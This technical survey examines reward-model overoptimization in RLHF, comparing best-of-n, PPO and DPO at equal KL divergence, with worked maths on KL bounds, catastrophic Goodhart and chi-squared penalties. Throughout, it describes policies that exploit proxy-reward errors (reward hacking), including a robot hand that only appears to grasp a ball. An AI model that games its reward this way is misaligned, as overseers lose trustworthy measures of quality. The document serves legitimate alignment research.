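# Where best-of-n, PPO and direct preference optimization begin to overoptimize, compared at equal KL divergence

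## Reward models, three ways to optimize for preferences, and KL divergence

Preference optimization adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. After pretraining on large amounts of text, it mostly continues whatever text it receives, so developers first fine-tune it on example answers. They then collect judgments about which of two answers is better and shift the probabilities toward the preferred kind. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, and optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers,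 but still rely on preference training for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

The reward model only approximates what people want. As optimization continues, response quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the training score keeps improving. This resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers have seen this pattern with best-of-n sampling, with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, and with direct methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. To compare these methods, they measure how far each has moved the model from where it started, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The starting model is called the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here is the model's distribution over responses.

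### Preference pairs and the proxy reward

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. People can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one, but an optimizer needs a score, which a comparison does not provide.

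The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%.

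To train a reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. The trained model's score is the *proxy reward*, which best-of-n and PPO optimize.

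The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers set it by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero.

The proxy contains errors partly because a reward model has limited capacity and learns from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of responses. It also picks up shortcuts, such as favoring longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by editing it and the edit made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs poorly predicts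 how much such errors will affect the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) argue that Bradley-Terry training is partly to blame because it captures which response wins but not by how much. As a result, they say, the proxy can end up arbitrarily far from the true reward even when the loss is at its minimum. This criticism applies most clearly when each pair has one hard label. If many people judged the same pair, the split of their votes would provide information about the size of the difference.

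### Best-of-n, PPO and direct alignment

For each prompt, best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a proxy reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of responses that reach the user, and that distribution counts as the optimized policy. With n = 1 it is the same as the reference policy, and a larger n selects more strongly for proxy reward. The extra computation happens when the model is used, since every answer requires n generations.

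PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the weights of a copy of the reference policy, using a set of prompts and a proxy reward model. In each round, the current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a gradient step makes the higher-scoring responses more probable, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. Because the updated policy generates the next round's responses, the text the reward model scores keeps shifting, possibly away from anything in its training data.

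A direct alignment algorithm also trains a copy of the reference policy, but it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In its standard form, it draws no new responses during training and uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely used version, DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) grouped DPO with IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. In all three, an *implicit reward* replaces the reward model. For a given response, it equals a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's probability.

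### KL divergence

The KL divergence of an optimized policy π from the reference policy π_ref is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, over responses drawn from π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two policies agree everywhere, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. If optimization eliminates C and leaves the policy at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the probabilities of A and B each rise by a ratio of 1.5, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is log 1.5 = 0.405 nats. C adds nothing because KL averages the log ratio over the responses the new policy produces. If optimization instead puts all the probability on C, the policy is (0, 0, 1), the ratio is 3 and the KL is log 3 = 1.099 nats, the maximum possible with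 this reference policy. A policy that always returns A has the same KL, whether A is the best response or the worst, because the formula doesn't include reward.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate a trained policy's KL by sampling responses from it and averaging the log-ratios. For best-of-n, they generally use a formula in n. Gao and colleagues plot their results against d = √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance, and much of the later literature does the same. The two policies in the example have d = 0.64 and d = 1.05.

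### The KL-penalized objective

KL also appears inside the training objective. The standard problem in RLHF is to find the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the expectation taken over prompts and the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training.

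This problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that does the rescaling. The operation goes by the name of exponential tilting. Give responses A, B and C proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. At β = 2 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 4.48, and the uniform reference becomes (0.12, 0.33, 0.55). At β = 0.5 the same rewards give (0.002, 0.12, 0.88). As β shrinks toward zero, the policy puts everything on the response with the highest proxy reward.

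Z(x) sums over every possible response, so it can't be computed for a real language model, and practical methods approach the optimum in other ways. PPO moves toward it with gradient steps. DPO starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward, which gives the implicit reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tilt a finite pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt as an idealized stand-in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

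The formula also shows how an imperfect proxy does damage. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, the tilt splits into two factors, exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). An error that is the same for every response drops out in the rescaling, but lowering β exponentially magnifies an error that favors some responses over others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the resulting loss of true reward and use it to explain why aggressive optimization goes wrong. Lowering β also magnifies the true reward, so the outcome depends on whether the highest proxy scores come mainly from true reward or from error.

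### Why researchers use a gold reward

Seeing quality peak and then fall requires measuring it many times during optimization, which is expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating a preference probability accurately takes many labels, that the effects are often small, and that fitting a curve requires measurements at many points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people cannot give numerical scores quickly enough to keep up with a training run.

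The common workaround is to use a second reward model that stands in for the human population. Its score is called the *gold reward*. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies and graded the results with the gold model. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

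Later studies keep this design but use bigger models. *APLOT* (2025) treats the score of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of the selected responses. Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also repeat the experiment with noisy labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, about a third of which contradict the gold ranking.

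Studies of direct alignment usually use a different gold measure. In the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and used the policy's *win rate*, the share of comparisons it won. A win rate ranges from 0 to 100% and depends on the opponent, so it can't be converted into the units of a gold reward model. With some care, we can still compare where the two measures peak.

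The synthetic design leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. Labelers sometimes choose answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such labels would reward the appearance too. Labels have also differed from researchers' intentions in language work. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labelers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. After closer training and supervision, their own labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

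A policy can also overfit the gold model when researchers use the gold model's judgments for training. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) checks for this by using GPT-4 as a second judge, and calls a model "hacked" if its gold score rises while its GPT-4 rating falls. A gold curve can therefore show that a policy is failing by the gold model's standard, but a rising curve does not establish that people would be pleased with the policy's responses.

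### Overoptimization and peak KL

*Overoptimization* is optimization that keeps improving the training objective while gold reward falls. Some papers also use the word for cases where quality only levels off. The *peak KL* is the KL divergence at which gold reward is highest.

The three-response example can show both. Keep the proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, and let the gold rewards be 0, 2 and 0.5. The proxy is right about A and B, but it badly overrates C. Tilting the uniform reference policy gives these changes in average reward:

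| β | KL (nats) | Change in proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +0.64 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.97 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | +1.21 | −0.16 |
| approaching 0 | 1.10 | +1.33 | −0.33 |

At first the tilt mostly removes probability from A, which has low proxy and gold reward, so gold reward rises. It peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.14 nats. After that, the policy gains proxy reward by replacing B with C, and gold reward falls, eventually below that of the initial policy.

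By the time gold reward peaks, the proxy reward has already risen far more than the gold reward. This gap can exist even if gold reward never peaks. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average, so the two curves separate from the start, but gold reward never declines. Gold reward declines only if the relation between proxy and gold changes as optimization proceeds. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that this happens on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well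 after it has stopped helping.

Human judgments show the same pattern. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with a range of KL penalties and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

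The peak of the gold curve is a better marker for comparing methods than the point where the proxy and gold curves first separate. That point depends on how the proxy is scaled, and with a noisy proxy the curves may not agree over any range. Finding the peak requires only the gold measure and the KL divergence, so it works equally well for DPO, which has no proxy reward model.

Peak KL, however, depends on the reward model and its data as well as on the method. Using a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues derive that peak KL should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their experiments, which used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward closely followed the square root of that logarithm, as their theory predicts, though the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or trained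 policies. Still, if one method learned from far more preference data than another, a difference in their peak KL is weak evidence of a difference between the methods themselves.

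## What the KL axis measures for each method, and what equal KL leaves unmatched

On a plot of gold reward against KL divergence, the KL values for best-of-n usually come from a formula, while those for PPO and DPO are estimated from samples. Both can be inaccurate, in different ways. Even when the values are accurate, two policies at the same KL may otherwise have little in common.

### The best-of-n formula

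Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same proxy reward, and that each response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat. Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, as a fraction: u = 0.9 means that it scores higher than 90% of what the reference policy produces. For draws from the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability for a response of rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under best-of-n:

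KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n when u has density n uⁿ⁻¹.

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, the prompt or the length of the responses. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 5.91 to 10 nats takes sixty times as many samples. The ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as probable as it was, a limit that training doesn't put on a policy.

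The formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the true KL is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true KL has practically reached its limit of log 2 = 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps growing with n.

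The error depends on how likely the n draws are to repeat a response. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Keeping this bound below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000 requires a δ of no more than about 5 in 100 million. Paragraph-length responses should easily meet that requirement, but answers to short factual questions won't. On prompts like "What is the capital of France?", which Beirami and colleagues used to illustrate the problem, the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20.

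They propose a better estimate that also uses the reference probability of the selected response. It followed the exact KL closely in their examples, though it can vary a lot between draws when a very rare response has the highest reward. In overoptimization plots, the formula's error can shift a best-of-n curve only to the right, so a peak KL read from the curve may be too high. On open-ended prompts, this error should be negligible.

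### Estimating KL for a trained policy

PPO and DPO have no such formula, and averaging log-ratios over sampled responses gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. The policy (0.12, 0.33, 0.55) from the earlier three-response example has a KL of 0.15 nats, but its log-ratios are about −1.01, −0.01 and 0.49, so a single sample can even give a negative estimate. The standard deviation of the log-ratios is 0.49, more than three times the KL, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL takes about 1,100 samples.

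*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reduce this noise. The KL between two policies' responses equals the sum, over token positions, of the expected KL between their next-token distributions. The usual estimate uses only the log-ratio of the sampled token at each position. But both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so one can compute the next-token KL exactly at each position and add up the results along the sampled response. The estimate remains unbiased, and the only noise left comes from which responses are sampled. This is an old statistical method called Rao-Blackwellization, but it was not widely used in RLHF when the paper appeared.

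KL divergence also depends on direction. The policy that dropped response C in the earlier example has a KL of 0.405 nats from the reference policy, but the reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is infinite, because the reference policy still produces C and the new policy never does. A policy can therefore lose whole kinds of answers while moving only a short way along the KL axis. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's objective contains an implicit penalty on a KL divergence in the other direction, measured from a recent version of the policy. That penalty slows training but doesn't give the policy's position on the axis. DPO computes its training log-ratios on responses from a fixed dataset, so they don't give that position either, and placing a DPO policy on the axis requires fresh samples from it.

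Researchers also have to choose between summing the log-ratios over a response's tokens and averaging them. The best-of-n formula describes whole responses, so only the sum is comparable with it. At 0.05 nats per token, a policy's KL from the reference policy is 5 nats on 100-token responses and 10 nats on 200-token responses. If training makes responses longer, the sum grows even when the change per token stays the same, and the average does not show this growth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines its KL penalty per token, so its values can't be plotted directly on the axis Gao and colleagues use.

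Reported KL is also an average over prompts. Best-of-n with a fixed n has the same KL on every open-ended prompt, whereas a trained policy with a reported KL of 5 nats may have moved 1 nat on one prompt and 9 on another. Temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens, changes the distributions being compared. If best-of-n draws its candidates at temperature 0.7, the formula gives its distance from the reference policy at temperature 0.7. The KL of a PPO policy measured against the reference policy at temperature 1 is a distance from a different distribution. Lower temperatures also make repeated responses more common, which makes the formula less accurate.

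### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two curves on the same axes compare methods only if most other things match:

- The reference policy has to be the same checkpoint. If one study starts from a pretrained model and another from a version fine-tuned on example answers, equal KL puts them at equal distances from different places.
- All methods should learn from the same preference pairs, since more comparisons push the peak to a higher KL.
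- The gold judge should be the same, and for win rates so should the opponent.
- The prompts used to measure KL and gold reward should be the same for every method, and preferably absent from training.
- Decoding has to match, including the temperature and the maximum response length. The length limit cuts off some of the log-ratio along with the text.

Best-of-n and PPO can also share a proxy reward model. DPO doesn't have one, so the closest match is to train it on the preference pairs used to train the proxy. The proxy may still be much smaller than the policy that DPO trains, and a study can't remove that difference without changing one of the methods. Comparing whole curves also helps, because one checkpoint per method doesn't show whether each method is before or past its peak.

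### How much reward a given KL can buy

Suppose now that all of this matches. The KL divergence then limits how much average reward any method can gain. Let π_β be the exponentially tilted policy described earlier, and Z its rescaling factor. Expanding the definition of KL gives an identity that holds for every policy π on a given prompt:

E_π[r] = β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first two terms on the right are the same for every policy whose KL from the reference policy equals that of π_β. The last term can only lower the reward, and it is zero only for π_β. The tilted policy π_β therefore has the highest average reward at its KL, and any other policy at that KL falls short by exactly β times its divergence from π_β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to show that a method with nearly optimal reward at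 a given KL must also be close to the tilted policy.

To turn this into a bound, write K for KL(π ‖ π_ref) and drop the last term. If the reward under the reference policy is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and so

E_π[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

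The gain in reward can grow at most in proportion to d, which is one reason to plot against d. When the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches this bound exactly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the bound also holds for other reward distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For rewards between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound R√(K/2).

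Best-of-n comes close to this limit. With normally distributed proxy rewards, its average gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws, which can be set against σ√(2K):

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain in proxy reward | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0σ | 1.1σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8σ | 1.9σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3σ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.2σ | 3.4σ |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3σ | 4.5σ |

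Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the available reward in every row, but it still differs from the tilted policy. Its shortfall of 0.2σ at n = 1,000 corresponds, by the identity above, to a divergence of about 0.7 nats from that policy.

The match is even closer for win rates. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that the policy that most often beats a fresh response from the reference policy at a given KL, as scored by the reward used for selection, weights responses by their rank u instead of their reward, with weights exp(cu). Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time and trails this optimum by less than one percentage point at equal KL, with the largest gap at n = 2. At n = 4 their formulas give 80.0% for best-of-n and about 80.4% for the optimum. For large n the two weightings nearly coincide, because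 almost all of the probability is on the top ranks, where log u is close to u − 1.

Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. If a model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens, best-of-n and the tilted policy become equivalent as responses get longer. Real language models satisfy neither assumption. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also uses strong assumptions to derive a related approximation, in which best-of-n behaves like a tilted policy whose β shrinks roughly as σ/√(2 log n).

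All these optimality results concern the reward the method optimizes. Aminian and colleagues point out that the earlier analyses of best-of-n assume the proxy reward equals the true reward. With an imperfect proxy, a method that raises proxy reward very efficiently per nat may also start to exploit the proxy's errors at a lower KL. The near-optimality of best-of-n is therefore not evidence that its gold reward peaks higher than PPO's, and it gives some reason to expect the peak at a lower KL.

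The ceiling does apply to gold reward, with σ now the spread of gold reward under the reference policy. Equal KL therefore gives two methods the same upper limit on their gain in gold reward, provided they distribute that KL similarly across prompts. A policy with 1 nat on one prompt and 9 on another has an average ceiling of 2.8σ, compared with 3.2σ for a policy with 5 nats on both. The uneven split can be better if rewards vary more on the second prompt.

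Preference data impose a second ceiling. In their simplified model with independent, normally distributed gold rewards, Aouad and colleagues show that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

from M comparisons, where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data say nothing about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM that suit the prompt. If p were 1 in 1,000, then 300,000 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats of useful movement. The proof makes no assumption about how the policy uses the comparisons, so in this model the ceiling holds for direct alignment as well as for methods with a reward model.

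### Why equal KL is not equal optimization

Two policies at equal KL have not necessarily optimized equally hard. Suppose the reference policy opens its answers in 20 equally likely ways, and training only makes it always use one of them. The KL is log 20 = 3.0 nats, about the same as best-of-54. If the opening doesn't affect the reward model's score, the trained policy has gained no proxy reward, while best-of-54 has gained more than two standard deviations.

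A policy can also change in an important way while its KL stays small. For example, a policy might sample from the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise return a single response whose reference probability is one in a billion. Its KL would be about 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. One user in a hundred would receive a response that the reference policy would almost never write, and that response could be harmful.

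Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They found clean trends with KL within each method, but PPO's KL increased much more than best-of-n's for the same change in reward, and the two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length between trained models that their KL estimates did not reflect. They suspect that an optimizer penalized on an estimated KL may learn to exploit the estimation errors. Best-of-n avoids that risk because it never optimizes against an estimate of KL.

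An equal-KL comparison is still useful as a measure of efficiency, meaning how much gold reward each method gains for a given departure from the reference policy. A low KL also has some value of its own, since Beirami and colleagues and others treat it as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities. But if one method's gold reward peaks at 4 nats and another's at 20, the second hasn't necessarily withstood five times as much optimization, because many of its nats may come from changes that affect neither reward model's score.

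### Heavy-tailed errors

The σ√(2K) bound fails if the reward has heavy tails, meaning the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction moves probability from ordinary responses to extreme ones. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Such responses score 1,500 on average, so raising their total probability to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 15 points, at a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the total probability of rewards above 1 million to 1 in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15 points, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. The KL needed for the same gain keeps shrinking further into the tail.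 With normally distributed rewards it grows instead, because the probability of extreme rewards falls too quickly.

If the extreme scores are errors and gold reward itself has light tails, gold reward barely changes, because the policy has changed only one response in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues show that in this case the gain in gold reward goes to zero along with the KL. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, when a policy gets very high proxy reward but no more gold reward than the reference policy. The proof also applies to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text, and it doesn't require the error to be independent of gold reward.

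Selecting responses by their score has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that samples from the reference policy until the proxy reward passes a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of gold reward and have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the threshold eventually returns average gold reward to the reference policy's level, because nearly every response that passes does so because of proxy error. Best-of-n with a very large n should behave similarly.

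The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether PPO would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training with a fixed penalty drives both reward and KL upward, though they are more worried about setups that hold KL at a target value. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that returning it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse, but these reward models show no clear sign of the problem.

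Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and gold reward are independent, both have light tails and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes gold reward grow without bound. Overoptimization shouldn't occur under those conditions, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on gold reward, although they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used. Dependence could cause overoptimization if, for example, the proxy is perfectly accurate on very good and very bad responses but noisy on middling ones. Optimizing strongly enough for high proxy scores then selects middling responses, because only they can have large positive errors. This happens even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

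### Chi-squared divergence

In the heavy-tail construction, KL barely registers a response that has become ten million times more probable, because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

In the first step of the construction above, where responses scoring over 1,000 had a 1% probability, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. In the second step it is about 100 million, even though the KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats.

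*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for penalizing this quantity. It defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive on the behavior of a base policy, which here is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. This is a stricter criterion than overoptimization, which begins when gold reward passes its peak.

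Their definition leads to a guarantee in a few lines. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the gold reward plus an error that has variance 1 − ρ² and no correlation with gold reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Whatever proxy gain remains must come from gold reward:

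gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

With ρ = 0.5 and χ² = 1, for example, a proxy gain of 0.95 standard deviations guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.17. The argument assumes finite variances but nothing else about the tails, and it allows the error to depend on gold reward. The result of Kwa and colleagues implies that a comparable guarantee in terms of KL would require restricting the tails.

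Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. These penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties, and the results were less sensitive to the penalty coefficient. The researchers applied the divergence to *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that a policy visits, which they estimated with an additional neural network. Part of their improvement over standard practice comes from using occupancy measures. Kwa and colleagues add that occupancy measures don't help if the divergence is still KL.

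Chi-squared divergence would also change the comparison between methods. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 499 at n = 1,000. The tilted policy with the same KL of 5.91 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 136,000 if rewards are normally distributed. Two policies with the same KL and nearly the same proxy reward can thus differ more than 270-fold in how strongly they favor responses that the reference policy rarely produced. A reward model has also had the least training data on those responses.

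As a horizontal axis, though, chi-squared divergence has serious drawbacks. It is hard to estimate from samples. For that tilted policy, half of the average comes from responses that the policy produces only about 3 times in 10,000, so a few hundred samples would usually miss them and give a value far too low. The guarantee is also a worst-case bound, which can fail to establish any gain for a policy that is in fact improving, so it doesn't locate the peak. And it depends on ρ, which researchers can measure against a gold reward model but have to estimate from limited judgments when the gold standard is people. Researchers have used chi-squared divergence more as a penalty, including in a variant of DPO, than as a scale for published curves.

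## Best-of-n sampling: where gold reward peaks

Best-of-n is the easiest of these methods to measure, because one large pool of responses per prompt gives the gold reward at every n. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Their models are small by current standards, but they used the same experimental design for PPO, and later studies copied it.

### The 2022 baseline

The prompts were instructions for a wide range of language tasks, taken from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned for two epochs on human-written answers. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of them to train the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the other 10,000 to measure validation loss. They also trained two smaller proxies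 but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.

The gold scores were rescaled to a variance of one, so gold rewards are measured in standard deviations. Each proxy's scores were also rescaled, because training on labels that always favor the higher gold score had left the proxies miscalibrated. Neither step changes which sample best-of-n picks, because rescaling keeps the proxy scores in the same order.

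Gold reward at every n was estimated without resampling, from one pool of N responses per prompt, by taking the response with the highest proxy reward in each subset of size n and averaging the gold rewards of those responses. The response ranked i-th from the bottom by proxy reward is the best in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets, so its gold reward has weight C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n). When n is small, the average covers many subsets, but at n = N there is only one, and the estimate rests on a single response per prompt. The right-hand end of a best-of-n curve is therefore usually its noisiest part.

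### The curve and its peak

The gold reward of best-of-n, measured from the reference policy's average, closely followed

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are fitted coefficients and d is the square root of the KL divergence, computed from n with the usual formula. In terms of KL, this is a gain of a√KL minus a loss of b·KL. The gain dominates at first because a square root rises steeply near zero.

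The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The peak is therefore at a KL of a²/(4b²), and its height is a²/(4b). The paper's caption to a plot of predicted maximum scores gives the maximum as a/(2b), which is the value of d at the peak, not the height.

The curve is a parabola in d, so gold reward rises and falls symmetrically in d, but in n the fall is much slower than the rise. Suppose gold reward peaks at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100 samples. Half the peak's d corresponds to a quarter of its KL, so 19 samples (2 nats) already give 75% of the maximum gain. Past the peak, the gain falls back to 75% of its maximum at 18 nats, or about 180 million samples, and gold reward returns to the reference policy's level at 32 nats, or about 200 trillion. With a proxy this good, best-of-n would need impractically many samples to overoptimize badly. With a worse proxy, whose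 peak is at 2 nats, the gain would be gone by 8 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the curve predicted the new gold scores accurately. This was a real prediction, but a smaller extrapolation than the sixty-fold increase in n suggests, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The parabola can't hold for every n, because it falls without limit, while best-of-n eventually settles on the response with the highest proxy reward, whose gold reward is finite.

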